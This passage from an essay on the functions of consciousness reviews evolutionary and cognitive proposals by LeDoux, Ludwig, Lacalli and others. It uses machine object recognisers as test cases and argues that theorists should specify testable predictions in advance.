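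Even if one of these proposals is right, visual experience may have no function of its own. Irina Mikhalevich points out that sensory consciousness could be a by-product of feelings such as pleasure and pain, or the other way round. Someone could accept that pain evolved to help animals choose and still think that the experience of seeing a teapot is only a by-product. Evidence that consciousness helps a crab weigh its needs is therefore only indirect evidence about what visual experience does for people.

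### One function or several

LeDoux (2025) argues in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* that there are several kinds of consciousness and that they need separate explanations. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished three. Anoetic consciousness is a tacit feeling with no explicit content, such as a gut feeling that something is right. Noetic consciousness is awareness of facts and objects. Autonoetic consciousness is awareness of oneself as existing through time.

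LeDoux suggests that tacit feelings made early mammals more flexible in foraging and avoiding danger than reflexes alone would have. When the frontal lobes expanded in primates, noetic consciousness may have let them use mental models to predict the results of their actions. LeDoux thinks that unconscious cognitive processing comes before every conscious thought and need not lead to one, so recognising a teapot may not require noetic consciousness, even though it uses knowledge of what teapots are. A feedforward recogniser resembles this unconscious processing, and its success is consistent with LeDoux's account but not predicted by it.

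"Functions of Consciousness in Visual Processing", a chapter of Dylan Ludwig's 2022 thesis, also favours several functions over one. Ludwig compares what the visual system can do with and without awareness, and suggests that consciousness makes vision more precise in space and time and better at handling complicated stimuli. On this account consciousness contributes to these abilities but is not necessarily required for them, so an unconscious machine need not be imprecise. If Ludwig is right, people who report no experience of a stimulus should do worse in particular ways, which researchers can check without settling whether any network is conscious.

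### Gaze control

Thurston Lacalli's proposal in *The function(s) of consciousness revisited* is one of the few evolutionary proposals specifically about vision. Lacalli accepts that, for simple sensations, an unconscious process could produce the same behaviour using the same amount of energy. To have been worth evolving, conscious vision should therefore have some feature that unconscious processes cannot duplicate.

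Lacalli suggests that the advantage comes from position-dependence. If small groups of neurons each produce one point of the visual scene, and the physical position of each group affects where its point appears, an animal could direct its gaze within the scene it experiences instead of relying only on reflexes that turn the eyes towards a stimulus. Infants would learn to do this as their vision develops, and in the process would learn that they can control what they do. On this account, evolution transferred part of the control of the eyes to a new conscious mechanism, rather than making an existing unconscious mechanism conscious.

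The success of object recognisers is no objection to Lacalli's proposal about conscious gaze control, because a recogniser receives a complete image and does not choose where to look. Machines that control a camera are a stronger objection. An unconscious network can find a face in an image, output its position and turn the camera towards it. The brain's reflexes also depend on position, since where activity occurs on a midbrain map helps determine where the eyes move. Lacalli needs to identify something that conscious gaze control does that these systems could not do, or could do only less efficiently. The proposal describes how conscious gaze control might work, but it is less clear why the same arrangement of neurons would fail without experience.

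### Imagination and evolutionary baggage

Some functions of consciousness may exist only because of how animals evolved. In *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) argue that animals need experiential awareness because they perceive and imagine with the same brain circuits. They define experiential awareness as the ability to tell the here and now from the past and possible futures. When an early mammal imagined a predator, the image could have set off the same automatic fear response as a real predator, so the mammal had to keep track of what was real to plan safely.

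Engineers can design a machine without automatic responses of this kind, so Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that machines could be arbitrarily intelligent without experiential awareness. Their argument illustrates how something might help animals without being necessary for machines. But they take no position on whether the awareness they define involves any feeling. A simple label that marks each signal as "real" or "imagined" would meet their definition, and many machines would need such a label too. For example, a robot that uses one system both to plan and to operate its emergency brake would need the label to avoid braking whenever it imagines a collision.

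### Functions that retreat

In 2011, noticing that a potted plant had taken the place of a keyboard was thought to require consciousness. Machines can now do this, but few people have concluded that these machines are conscious. If people respond the same way whenever a machine masters a new task, they will end up defining the function of consciousness as whatever machines cannot yet do.

Experiments on people can have the same effect. In one that Koch describes, Filip Van Opstal and colleagues briefly showed people four masked digits and then four visible ones, and asked whether the average of the visible digits was above 5. People answered about 25 milliseconds more slowly when the average of the unseen digits was on the opposite side of 5 from the average of the visible ones. Koch remarks that adding up several numbers had seemed clearly to require consciousness. A workspace theorist can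 reply that the brain estimated the average in parallel, without adding the digits one by one. That may well be true, but the theorist should have been able to say so before seeing the result.

Some definitions of what consciousness does make it almost inevitable that their defenders will retreat when a machine succeeds at a task. Koch and Tononi wrote that machines can take over any task that can be described in isolation from other tasks. Once a machine has learned to spot odd pictures, defenders can say that the task was isolated after all. Lamme's suggestion that consciousness solves problems no dedicated module can solve has a similar weakness. The popular idea that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible is weaker still, because nobody has said how flexible an unconscious system may be.

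A theorist can also keep the proposed function by saying that the successful machine must be conscious. Dehaene and colleagues would accept this for a machine with the right kind of broadcasting and self-monitoring. This is reasonable if the theorist has described the right kind beforehand. If the theorist decides only afterwards whether a machine has disproved the function or become conscious, no result can count against the theory.

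Someone who gives up a claim because the evidence is against it isn't retreating but doing what scientists should do. Someone who claimed only that experience helps *people* with a task doesn't have to give that claim up when a machine does the task unconsciously. But they then can't cite a network's failure on strange poses or spatial inconsistencies as support, since they don't count its success as evidence against the claim.

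### What to predict in advance

To avoid these problems, a theorist should first specify the kind of function. A theorist who claims that consciousness is necessary for a function should name the task, the accuracy required and how much training on similar examples the machine may have, and should give a test for consciousness that does not depend on the task. Integrated information theory meets this last requirement well, because Φ could be used to determine whether the machine is conscious before it sees any pictures, if anyone could calculate Φ for a large system.

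Claims about contributing functions should make predictions about people. For example, workspace theorists claim that only conscious information can pass from one operation to another. To test this, experimenters could mask some digits so that people report seeing nothing, and show others just faintly enough that people report seeing something but are no better at judging whether the digit is above 5. If people made this simple judgement correctly 58% of the time in both conditions, they would then do a second task, adding 2 to the digit before judging it.

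A score of 58% again corresponds to knowing the answer on 16% of trials. If people lose a tenth of what they know in the extra step, they should score about 57%. The workspace theory implies that they should reach 57% only with the digits they report seeing, and should fall to 50% with the masked ones. Several hundred trials in each condition would distinguish 57% from 50%. This design would avoid a weakness of Remiszewski and colleagues' experiment with unseen words, where an ordinary loss of signal could explain why people did worse on complicated decisions.

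A theorist can also make predictions about the resources a task requires. Lacalli compares conscious processes with unconscious ones that use the same amount of energy, and the case for recurrence rests largely on how many parts it saves. A huge network that recognises hidden objects does not refute the claim that experience, or the recurrent processing that constitutes it, lets a small brain do so with few resources. But the theorist must specify how few, or they could always say that the machine used too many parts.
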